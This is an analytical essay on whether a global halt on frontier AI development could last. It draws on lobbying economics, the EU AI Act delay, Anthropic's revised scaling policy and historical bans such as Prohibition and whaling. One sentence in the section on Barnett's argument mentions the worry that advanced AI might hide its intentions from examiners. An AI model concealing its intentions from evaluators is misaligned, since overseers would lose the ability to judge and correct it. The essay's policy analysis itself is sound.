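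Ten years later, the companies would have written off that equipment and bought chips suited to inference, and lenders would have been repaid or taken a loss. Buildings and power lines last longer, but other customers can use them. The fairly few people able to advance general AI would have moved to narrow AI, to other work or to a country outside the agreement. A researcher who was 35 when the halt began would be 65 after thirty years, and students would have little reason to learn those skills.

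New shareholders would also have less to be angry about. Someone who bought the share in the earlier example for $57 earns the normal 10% return under the halt and has lost nothing. They would still like the price to return to $100, but that would happen only if the company could compete once the halt ended.

After a long enough halt, nobody would know which companies could profit from ending it. Suppose lifting the halt would be worth $40 billion to the AI industry. If four established companies each expected a quarter of that, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of success would be worth $100 million to each, enough to justify the $50 million campaign from the earlier example. If forty companies had an equal chance of profiting, the average stake would be $1 billion and the same rise would be worth only $10 million to each. No company would pay for the campaign alone, even though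 the industry's total gain would be the same. A trade association could collect the money, but some companies would try to avoid contributing.

The strength of this lobby would depend partly on whether governments allowed inference, the running of existing models. A ban on inference would bankrupt some companies and provoke much fiercer opposition at the start, but few of those companies would survive to keep fighting. A halt that allowed inference would do less damage and leave a profitable industry in place, with lobbyists, customers and a few established firms that expected to lead again. Some of those firms would probably press for an end to the halt, perhaps for decades, while others would probably prefer the protection it gave them from new competitors.

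The halt would also create groups with an interest in keeping it, since inspectors, operators of monitored data centres and staff at alignment research institutes would owe their jobs to it. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that stable societies gradually accumulate interest groups that defend existing arrangements even when the country would be better off without those arrangements. Chip-exporting countries would adjust more slowly than companies. Taiwan would still sell chips for phones, cars and inference, but if it lost a large part of its export income, its government would have a reason to raise the issue at every review of the agreement.

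Organised pressure would therefore probably peak early and then weaken, while the loss to everyone else grew. If, for illustration, the companies' stake shrank by 10% a year, about a third of it would remain after ten years and 4% after thirty. The income gap in the IMF case would grow to 5% after ten years and 16% after thirty. This pattern is untested because there has been no comparable halt, and it could change if a country outside the agreement kept the industry going.

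The late loss would need a different advocate, most likely a finance ministry. Governments in rich countries collect about a third of national income in tax, so they would bear about a third of any lost output, which is the s in Olson's inequality. A government can also act without first getting thousands of strangers to contribute. Olson called such a group encompassing because its share of a society's income is so large that it has to care about the total. A treasury official who saw pension costs rise and tax receipts lag could have as strong a financial motive as any chip maker had at the start. Unlike the chip maker, the government would also have to answer for the danger to the whole country if it restarted development and lost control of the result.

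## Industrial competitiveness as an argument for loosening restraint

A finance ministry that wanted to end a halt would probably argue that it was hurting the country's competitiveness. This could mean an absolute loss, where the country produces less than it otherwise would have, or a relative loss, where it loses ground to other countries. Three members of a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI claimed both in *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, to oppose a proposed six-month pause. They warned that a pause would delay medical advances and cheaper clean energy, and that it would erode America's advantages over China. If China had paused too, the medical advances would still have been delayed, but the United States would have kept its lead.

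The table shows the difference in the IMF case for two equally rich countries, A and B. It gives their output after thirty years, with output under a halt set at 100.

| Who halts | A's output | B's output | A's output as a share of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 116 | 116 | 100% |
| A alone | 100 | 116 | 86% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100% |

A gives up 16 whether or not B joins, but B's participation keeps A from falling behind B. Trade could change A's loss in the middle row. A might lose less than 16 if it bought B's AI, or more if its exporters lost customers to B's exporters.

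In Gan's model, both rivals would do better under a shared pause, but racing remains a stable outcome because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. A treaty therefore has to convince each government that the other will comply.

### Rivalry that survives a shared halt

Even if every country obeyed the treaty, some would gain more than others from the AI that remained legal. The benefit from existing models and narrow AI would depend on a country's data centres, electricity and mix of industries. If permitted AI cut car makers' costs by 10% in one country and 2% in another (invented figures), the second country's car makers would lose sales although both countries had complied. The limit on training would also prevent countries that had hoped to build their own leading models from legally catching up.

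Suspected cheating would also revive the fear of falling behind. The critics of the 2023 pause proposal pointed out that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons despite a treaty against them. Gan finds that suspicions are harder to resolve when rivals are evenly matched. If the follower in the main example had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two countries of similar strength would therefore need the most inspection, even though they might find it easiest to agree on fair terms.

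Governments might also fear being the last to restart. In Gan's example, so many chips pile up during a three-year pause that a rival restarting four months late would already have lost the race. Finke suggests requiring four months' notice to leave a treaty, but this would help only governments that reacted quickly. If every member had to give its own notice, a government that took four months to decide would restart four months after the first to leave. Chips may not pile up like this over decades, but a government that believed they had would want to leave first.

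### The delay to the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI without halting its development. It imposes duties in stages, and the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls machinery. In July 2026 the EU postponed the start of those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products.

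American technology companies did most of the early lobbying against the EU's AI Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. On 3 July 2025 they were joined by the heads of 46 European companies and associations, among them Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral. The European group asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and on the separate duties for general-purpose models due to take effect that August.

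The executives' main argument was competitiveness. The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* quotes their warning that complex rules endangered "the development of European champions" and the ability of other industries to use AI as widely as global competition required. They feared that European companies would build and adopt AI more slowly than American or Chinese ones. They were not asking for protection from exempt rivals in their home market, since foreign firms that sell AI in the EU must also obey the Act.

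The executives also made the practical argument that enforcement should wait until standards and guidance were ready, Silicon Canals reports. Technical standards turn a broad legal duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into steps a company can follow and test, and the standards for high-risk systems were late. The Commission had said in June that it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance weren't ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). When the executives wrote in July, the Commission declined to offer a general grace period.

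The Commission's later decisions are a rough test of the two arguments. It published its code of practice for general-purpose models a week after the letter, and the duties on those models began on schedule in August 2025. The high-risk standards remained unfinished, and in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The executives had used the competitiveness argument to seek a delay to both sets of duties, but the Commission proposed one only where the standards were missing. The comparison is imperfect because the duties on general-purpose models fall on a few developers, most of them American, while the high-risk duties affect companies across European industry.

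The EU's official explanation, given in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also cites late standards and late national enforcement bodies, which legislators say had made compliance more burdensome than expected. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from a coalition of digital rights groups and their allies, argues that companies were heavily involved in writing the standards. That doesn't prove that they slowed the work on purpose, but it means that an industry can cite a delay it helped to cause.

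Unfinished standards don't fully explain the final law. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the standards, so that it could bring the rules forward once the standards were ready, as CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early. Fixed dates also help the Act's supporters, because another late standard can't automatically postpone the duties.

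The legislators also made changes unrelated to timing. They moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime and into separate safety rules to avoid overlapping requirements. They also softened companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, citing the burden on smaller firms. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objected that the proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" that the Commission had promised. But the same law also added a restriction by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Late standards explain why the EU had to act before August 2026, but the pressure for competitiveness better explains why it also lightened other rules.

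### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic voluntarily promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards weren't ready in time. The promise was part of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks that set stricter levels of safeguards for more capable models. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise.

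Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and a company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

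Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It said that its tests couldn't establish how dangerous a model was. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Government policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, Anthropic could not provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of protection against model theft was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

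Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the revision's main purpose was to correct design flaws. Declaring that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold could have forced the company to pause, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

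Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would prefer a joint stop to a race but none dares to stop alone. He says some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, an offer of mutual restraint wouldn't persuade those companies to stop, and governments would have to compel them.

Critics mostly accepted that the old promise was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had used it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that this helped quiet criticism of its part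 in the AI race. The policy had always allowed revisions, and its second version explicitly let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, are more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own policies. They add that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for regulation.

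The new policy still contains two promises to delay, both limited to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show the risk is contained, and if its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. By July 2026 Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too.

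### How Washington and Beijing answered the calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei asked for the kind of collective restraint that the February policy treats as necessary. Governments' first replies were hostile. NDTV reported that Donald Trump wrote, "the only one that is happy about it is China". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and help nobody.

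Trump's objection concerns only relative loss and assumes that China would keep going while American companies slowed down. Beijing's rejection of the plan makes it doubtful that China was happy about it. Guo condemned competition between countries, which is not the same as refusing a limit that would bind both. Neither reply shows what either government would do if the other made a credible offer to stop.

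### What these cases can show about a treaty

The AI Act regulates uses of AI in one bloc, and Anthropic's policy bound one company. Neither applied worldwide or stopped development entirely, so both left those they covered at risk of falling behind competitors. A global halt would largely remove that risk. Anthropic's remaining promises suggest that it would accept more restraint if its rivals did, but nobody has tested them. Two cases of loosening are also too few to tell how often restraint survives.

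The EU and Anthropic cases show that the fear of falling behind can weaken a restraint before it has cost anything. The EU postponed the high-risk duties before they began, and Anthropic gave up its pledge before it ever had to pause. Restraints already in operation lasted better. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. Those restraints may have survived because people had adapted to them, or because they were cheaper. If adaptation was the reason, a halt would be most fragile from the signing of the treaty through the first few years of enforcement.

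Uncertain evidence would be as much of a problem for a treaty as it was for Anthropic. A treaty that bound every developer would address the complaint about careless rivals, but it wouldn't make the danger easier to measure. Defenders of a halt might have to justify a growing economic loss with tests that couldn't show whether the risk was high or low.

Unfinished preparations could give opponents a respectable reason for delay, as they did in Europe. The MIRI draft needs inspectors, a system for tracking chips and a workable definition of banned research. If any of these was late, a government that disliked the halt could ask for more time without arguing that its industry mattered more than safety. Negotiators could reduce that risk by settling the inspection rules before the treaty took effect, or by agreeing that the ban on large training runs would start on a fixed date even if preparations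 were unfinished.

The executives' request took about a year to become law, through the Commission, the Parliament and the member states. Anthropic needed only its board's approval. A country that wanted to leave a halt would be closer to Anthropic's position than to the EU's, because it would not need the other participants' consent.

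## Earlier bans that ended under rising costs, and bans that lasted

A government that left an AI halt would be reversing a decision to give something up, as governments have done before. The United States ended Prohibition, a moratorium on offshore drilling and a ban on exporting crude oil after the cost of each had risen. But Germany closed its last nuclear power stations during an energy crisis, and a supposedly temporary pause on commercial whaling has lasted 40 years. How the cost of each ban grew, and who stood to gain from repeal, gives some idea of what might end an AI halt.

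### Prohibition and the missing tax on alcohol

From January 1920 the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks. The federal government gave up most of its income from alcohol taxes, which had supplied nearly a third of its revenue in 1910. The legal scholars Donald Boudreaux and Adam Pritchard have argued that Congress could afford this only because it had gained the power to tax incomes in 1913. Income tax revenue grew so much during the First World War that the government ran a surplus in every year of the 1920s, so few voters had reason to miss the alcohol revenue.

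Once the Depression began, the taxes and jobs that legal alcohol would bring became a reason to end Prohibition. Income tax receipts fell from $2.4 billion in the 1930 fiscal year to less than $0.75 billion in 1933, and the federal budget went from a surplus to a deficit of $2.6 billion. The best-funded campaign group, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, had rich backers such as the industrialist Pierre du Pont, who hoped that a tax on drink would let Congress cut income taxes.

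Congress went from toughening Prohibition to voting for its repeal in under four years. In 1928 Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, carried 40 of the 48 states against an opponent who didn't. In March 1929, months before the stock market crash, Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for a first offence to five years. As late as 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored the Prohibition amendment, joked that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. In February 1933 the Senate voted for repeal by 63 to 23 and the House by 289 to 121. That December Utah became the 36th state to ratify repeal, which gave it the required three-quarters of the states.

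Lost tax revenue only partly explains the repeal of Prohibition. Gangs supplied drinkers throughout the 1920s, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. A presidential commission reported in 1931 that enforcement was failing, although it still opposed repeal. The Democrats promised repeal in 1932, but they would probably have won that year anyway because of mass unemployment. Alcohol taxes raised only $259 million in the 1934 fiscal year, about a tenth of the previous year's deficit.

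Years of failed enforcement explain why so many voters were ready to drop the ban, but the Depression better explains why Congress abandoned it only four years after toughening it in 1929. The Depression gave the campaigners a new argument and put their allies in power. Du Pont didn't get what he wanted, because Congress kept the income tax and raised the top rate again in 1935.

### Offshore drilling and the price of petrol

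In 1981 Congress stopped the government from selling drilling leases off Northern California. Almost every member from California, in both parties, supported the measure, and Ronald Reagan signed it, according to *Chronology of Moratoria on Offshore Drilling*. The measure barred the Interior Department from spending money on the sales. Spending laws last a year, so Congress had to keep renewing the ban. It did, and extended the ban to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, parts of Alaska and part of the Gulf of Mexico. President George H. W. Bush added a ban of his own in 1990, which Bill Clinton later extended to 2012.

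Oil companies and the Treasury bore most of the ban's cost, which depended on the price of oil. Regular petrol rose from about $3.10 a gallon in January 2008 to $4.11 in July. Federal revenue from the offshore areas that remained open reached $18.0 billion that fiscal year, after never exceeding $7.6 billion in the previous ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*. This revenue gave politicians a rough idea of what the closed areas might earn.

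In June 2008 President George W. Bush said he would lift the presidential ban on offshore drilling once Congress had lifted its own, but he lifted it on 14 July without waiting. A House subcommittee voted 9 to 6 that summer to keep the congressional ban, but petrol was expensive and an election was approaching. Congress left its ban out of the law that funded the government beyond 30 September, so the ban expired and supporters of drilling did not have to win a vote on drilling itself.

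*Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty, 2010) gives other reasons why the ban ended. Better technology had made deep-water drilling easier, and supporters argued that the United States was falling behind other coastal countries that allowed more of it. The ban also expired two weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when Congress was desperate to help the economy. But the technology and foreign competition had developed over years, while petrol prices had jumped within months, so the price best explains why the ban ended in 2008.

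Repeal could hardly have helped motorists. The government's energy statisticians had calculated in 2007 that opening the closed areas would have no significant effect on oil prices before 2030. Petrol did fall to about $1.60 by the end of December, but the recession caused that. Voters and politicians had turned against the ban over high prices that ending it would have done little to lower. In a slump, they could likewise turn against an AI halt over losses that ending it would not recover.

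Offshore drilling policy also kept changing after the repeal. In March 2010 the Obama administration proposed more drilling in some areas, and three weeks later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. According to CBS News, Donald Trump restricted drilling off several southeastern states shortly before the 2020 election. Joe Biden withdrew 625 million acres from development, and Trump reversed that when he returned to office. His administration has since proposed lease sales covering 1.3 billion acres, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program*.

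The US government last auctioned drilling rights in the Pacific in 1984, and the first new sales off California are tentatively due in 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump administration takes first step toward offering new offshore oil drilling leases* (2026). Companies may not want many of the leases. In August 2026, even after war with Iran had pushed oil prices to four-year highs, they bid on only about 0.4% of the acreage on offer in the Gulf, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026). Oil companies had found that shale fields on land were quicker and cheaper to develop. AI companies might similarly move their money elsewhere during a long halt, but the possible profits from returning would be far larger than those from offshore drilling.

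### The ban on exporting crude oil

Congress ordered a ban on most exports of American crude oil in 1975, two years after Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States. The ban cost very little for more than three decades. American production was falling and imports were rising, so few companies had oil they wanted to sell abroad.

Shale drilling changed that. From January 2010 to April 2015, production rose by nearly 80% to 9.7 million barrels a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Exports and Related Provisions in P.L. 114-113*. Pipelines couldn't carry all the new oil to refineries, and American crude became much cheaper than foreign crude of similar quality. The gap reached $30 a barrel in 2011. Selling a barrel abroad cost $6 to $8 in transport and fees, so an exporter could have made more than $20 extra on it.

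Producers wanted to export, but independent refiners profited from the discount on American crude and lobbied to keep the ban. Their spokesman appealed to drivers by citing a New Hampshire survey in which 78% of likely voters wanted the government to be certain about the effect on petrol prices before allowing exports, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO sees differing crude, product price impacts with more exports*. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had reviewed studies of the question, and its *Changing Crude Oil Markets* (2014) concluded that exports would probably raise the price of American crude but lower the price of fuel. Petrol prices follow the world market, so refiners had been keeping the discount rather than passing it on to drivers.

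In October 2015 the House passed a bill to end the US crude oil export ban, 261 to 159, but the White House opposed it. Two months later supporters added the repeal to a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. In exchange, Democrats got longer tax credits for renewable energy, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Budget Deal Includes Repeal of US Crude Oil Export Ban* (2015). Independent refiners got a small tax break, and American-flagged cargo ships got larger subsidies. The House approved the spending bill 316 to 113 and the Senate 65 to 33.

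By then the discount had almost disappeared. It was under $1 a barrel in January 2016, so most exports would have lost money, and only about 27,000 barrels a day went to newly permitted destinations in the first two months. If the ban's current cost had been decisive, Congress would have acted in 2011 or 2012. Producers wanted the right to export as a kind of insurance against another large discount. The fall in world oil prices from above $100 to below $40 a barrel also made them more eager to remove any disadvantage.

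Cheap oil probably made repeal safer for politicians too. Petrol cost about $2 a gallon in December 2015, so drivers were unlikely to blame exports for higher prices. An AI halt could end in a similar way, during a quiet period when the danger from AI seemed remote and the halt's opponents had something to trade.

The producers were right about the long run. Exports rose from less than half a million barrels a day in 2015 to almost 3 million in 2019, according to GAO's *Crude Oil Markets* (2020). Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because shale production was already rising before Congress lifted the ban. Refiners' profit margins probably shrank, and demand fell for the American tankers that had carried crude between domestic ports. The law that ended the ban also lets a president restrict exports again in an emergency, for up to a year at a time.

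### Germany's nuclear exit

In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new nuclear power stations in Germany and limited how much electricity the existing ones could still produce. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the existing stations' working lives by an average of 12 years. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension for three months and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. On 30 June that year Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, voted by 513 to 79 to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022.

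Electoral politics may also have influenced Merkel. Two weeks after the disaster, her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a rich state it had governed for almost 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. But her reversal came before that vote, and a purely electoral motive doesn't explain why nearly every party supported the 2011 law.

Closing Germany's nuclear plants had a large cost that was hard for voters to see. Nuclear power had supplied about 22% of the country's electricity in 2010, and power stations burned more coal and gas to replace part of it. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures cost Germany billions a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. The deaths were estimated with statistical models, so nobody could name the people who had died because of the policy.

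The cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out became visible in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies after invading Ukraine. In August the European wholesale price of gas passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its level in early 2021. Three reactors were still running. The opposition Christian Democrats wanted to keep them, as did the Free Democrats, who governed with the Greens and the Social Democrats. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered his ministers to let them run until 15 April 2023, and the reactors closed on that day. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans called the closure a mistake and 34% supported it.

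A large shock and a majority opposed to the exit therefore delayed it by only three and a half months. By 2022 there was much less to save, because the three remaining reactors supplied only about 6% of Germany's electricity. The government also had other ways to cope, including importing liquefied gas and bringing coal plants back from reserve. The Greens, who had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, would probably have left the coalition before accepting a long extension.

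The companies that might have fought for the reactors had also adapted. They had planned for closure for a decade, had not ordered fuel for further years, and had settled their legal claims in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. The head of RWE, one of the operators, said it was too late to change course. This is some evidence that an industry's resistance fades during a long ban, and AI companies' resistance to a halt might fade too.

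Restarting Germany's nuclear plants gets harder every year because the operators are dismantling them. In October 2025 RWE blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria. If a halt stopped AI training but let companies keep buying chips, restarting would get easier over time, because the chips available for training would accumulate. Germany's experience is a better guide to a halt that also let hardware and skills disappear.

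### The whaling moratorium

Governments founded the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946 to manage whale hunting, but for decades it allowed companies to kill far more whales than the populations could replace. In July 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Indigenous communities could continue their traditional hunts. The ban was meant to be temporary, and members agreed to assess whale numbers and consider new limits by 1990.

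Scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely catch, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC) accepted it in 1994. But the commission's members never agreed on the accompanying inspection rules, so catch limits stayed at zero. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect because changing a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority. Japan tried again to lift the moratorium in 2018 and lost by 41 to 27.

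Over the same period, the gain from lifting the ban shrank. Petroleum and vegetable oils had already replaced whale oil. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s and now eat a few thousand. Norwegian whalers usually catch far fewer whales than their government allows. Outside a few coastal towns, hardly anyone loses income because of the moratorium.

Many people also came to see killing whales as wrong even when the population was healthy. The United States threatened to cut off fishing rights for countries that defied the IWC, which helped persuade Japan to accept the ban in the 1980s. Low cost, moral conviction and American pressure all favored the ban, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

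Some countries that still wanted to hunt whales avoided the moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway had formally objected to it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission (IWC), rejoined with a reservation, and resumed in 2006. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters. Together they kill far fewer whales than the industry did in the 1960s, so the moratorium still achieves most of its purpose. Three countries opting out would do more damage to an AI halt if one of them could build frontier AI.

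### Sudden shocks and slow losses

The table sets the five bans side by side.

| Ban | What it forbade | How the cost changed | Who wanted it to end | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, 1920–1933 | Making and selling alcoholic drinks | Income tax hid it until the Depression | Rich taxpayers, brewers, many drinkers | Ended after a slump and a change of government |
| Offshore drilling moratorium, 1981–2008 | New leases off much of the coast | Jumped with the oil price | Oil companies, motorists | Expired when Congress didn't renew it |
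| Crude export ban, 1975–2015 | Most exports of crude oil | Low for 35 years, then rose with shale output | Oil producers | Ended in a bargain with opponents |
| German nuclear exit, 2011 law | Nuclear power after 2022 | Became visible in 2022, when little capacity was left | Opposition parties, most voters by 2023 | Held, with a short delay |
| Whaling moratorium, since 1986 | Commercial whaling | Fell as demand shrank | Japan, Norway, Iceland | Held, though some countries opted out or left |

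The crude export ban is the clearest evidence that slowly accumulating losses are not enough to end a ban. If they were, pressure for repeal should grow with a ban's age, but in 2010, when the export ban was 35 years old, almost nobody was campaigning against it. Five years later it was gone. Congress renewed the drilling moratorium every year from 1981, then dropped it in a single summer. Years of failed enforcement helped end Prohibition, but Congress still toughened the law just before the Depression.

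All three American bans ended after their cost had risen sharply within about five years. Campaigners wanted future taxes, leases or export sales, and could not recover what the country had lost in earlier decades. The equivalent for an AI halt would be the gain available from ending it now. The IMF's half-point of extra annual growth would gradually open up a 5% income gap over ten years, so these cases suggest it might not end a halt on its own.

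That help could come from a recession, from a country outside the agreement that pulled ahead, or from a technical change that governments hadn't foreseen, as it did with shale drilling. Better chips or methods might greatly increase the economic gains from a restart within two or three years, even if the halt had seemed to cost little for the previous twenty.

For a shock to end a ban, someone must also be ready to use it. Oil producers had organised before Congress voted on exports. Wealthy taxpayers had funded the campaign against Prohibition since the 1920s, when most brewers had closed or switched to other products. So the industry that loses most at the start of a ban may not be the one that ends it. People concerned about public finances can take over the campaign, and a finance ministry would have a similar motive during an AI halt.

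### How the choice of cases and the danger limit the comparison

Five cases can't show how often bans survive. Three of them were chosen because they ended, and people remember them because their endings were dramatic. Other cases would give a different impression. Canada's closure of the Newfoundland cod fishery lasted decades, and the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals has held almost everywhere. Many other restrictions probably expired unnoticed or lasted because they cost nothing, and nobody has compiled a full list.

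In four of the five cases, a country also made the decision alone. Germany could close its reactors without needing China to do the same, and it could import electricity from neighbours that kept their reactors. Only the whaling moratorium depended on cooperation among rivals, and it regulates a small industry.

The measurable costs of these bans were much smaller than the costs some economists expect from an AI halt. Alcohol taxes brought in about 0.6% of American GDP in 1936, well after repeal. A discount of $10 a barrel on all American crude would have cost producers at most about $20 billion in 2011, or a little over 0.1% of GDP, and refiners gained much of what producers lost. A halt that left national income 5% lower after ten years than it would otherwise have been would test voters' patience more than any of these bans did.

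But the danger would also be far greater. Lifting Prohibition risked more drunkenness, a familiar harm that states could limit by staying dry, as Mississippi did until 1966. An oil spill can ruin a coastline, but the government can suspend drilling afterwards. Nobody could undo a mistake with superintelligence. Both bans that lasted were responses to harm that people thought irreversible, which suggests that such fears help a ban last. But they were also the two with little left to gain from repeal, and five cases are too few to separate those explanations.

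Whether a ban lasts may depend as much on past disasters as on the size of the danger. German voters remembered fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 and then watched Fukushima on television. A spill off Santa Barbara in 1969 had turned Californians against drilling, but by 2008 many Americans were too young to remember it, and Deepwater Horizon had not yet happened. A successful AI halt would prevent the disaster that might have sustained support for it, so most of its supporters would have to act on an argument about something that had never happened.

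### Barnett's case that a pause would be hard to end

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, made the opposite prediction in a 2023 debate on pausing AI, arguing that a temporary pause could easily become permanent. He wrote that people lifted some earlier moratoriums quickly, such as scientists' voluntary 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, while governments turned others into lasting bans, such as those on human cloning. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

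Barnett described three ways a long halt could come about: governments could write an indefinite ban into law, extend a temporary pause as Merkel did in 2011, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. He thought extension was the natural outcome because it would be so hard to prove a new system safe. The main worry about advanced AI is that it might hide its intentions even under close examination, and no test may ever rule that out. Workers who feared for their jobs and people who preferred things as they were might also defend the pause.

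He argues that governments might keep extending a pause because they feared the sudden jump in capability that an overhang could cause when the pause ended. An overhang could therefore strengthen the case for keeping a halt as well as the campaign to lift it. Which effect was stronger would depend on how many people still believed in the danger.

Barnett didn't welcome this prospect. He expected the value of extra safety research to shrink over time while the cost of waiting grew. He also thought a long pause would need something close to a world government with intrusive surveillance, because any country that broke the pause could become extremely rich. He pointed out that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though countries gain much less from being one.

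Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises the debate and the replies. David Manheim, who supports strict regulation of AI, came to accept that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he didn't believe a policy would last indefinitely once people agreed it no longer served a purpose. Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause, expected countries outside the agreement to catch up, which would put governments under growing pressure to lift the pause as fast as possible and leave no time for a gradual restart.

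Scott Alexander, the blog's author, thought a pause would have to be temporary because training a dangerous AI would eventually take no more than a laptop, and he doubted that governments would be willing to ban laptops. When he entered drastic limits on computing power into an online forecasting tool, its predicted date for a technological singularity moved from 2040 to 2070 at the latest. He conceded that people a century ago would have thought California could not stop most housebuilding without a police state, yet the state has nearly done so without one. Others in the debate argued that countries would sooner drop a pause than accept the surveillance Barnett described. If so, Barnett's worry about world government is a reason to expect a pause to fail.

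Past bans support parts of both positions. A three-month suspension in Germany became a permanent exit, and the IWC's temporary pause on whaling has lasted 36 years past its review date. The whaling ban also counts somewhat against Manheim, because it survived a vote in which a bare majority called it unnecessary, although the large minority still thought it served a purpose. Barnett lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that became permanent, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and governments had to negotiate a new treaty two years later. In the cases that lasted, few powerful groups had much to gain from repeal. Barnett expects the gain from breaking an AI pause to be enormous, so those cases are a poor guide to the pause he describes.

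The vote needed to repeal a ban also matters, though less than one might expect. Prohibition lasted less than 14 years even though ending it took a constitutional amendment. The whaling moratorium, which takes a three-quarters majority to lift, is still in force. Germany's parliament could have reversed the nuclear exit by an ordinary vote at any time. A difficult repeal procedure can protect a ban when opinion is divided, but it didn't save Prohibition once opinion had turned far enough against it.

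Requiring supporters to renew a ban carries a different risk, as the drilling moratorium shows. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing it. If governments can't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He warns that a known expiry date lets opponents concentrate their lobbying around it and developers prepare to restart.

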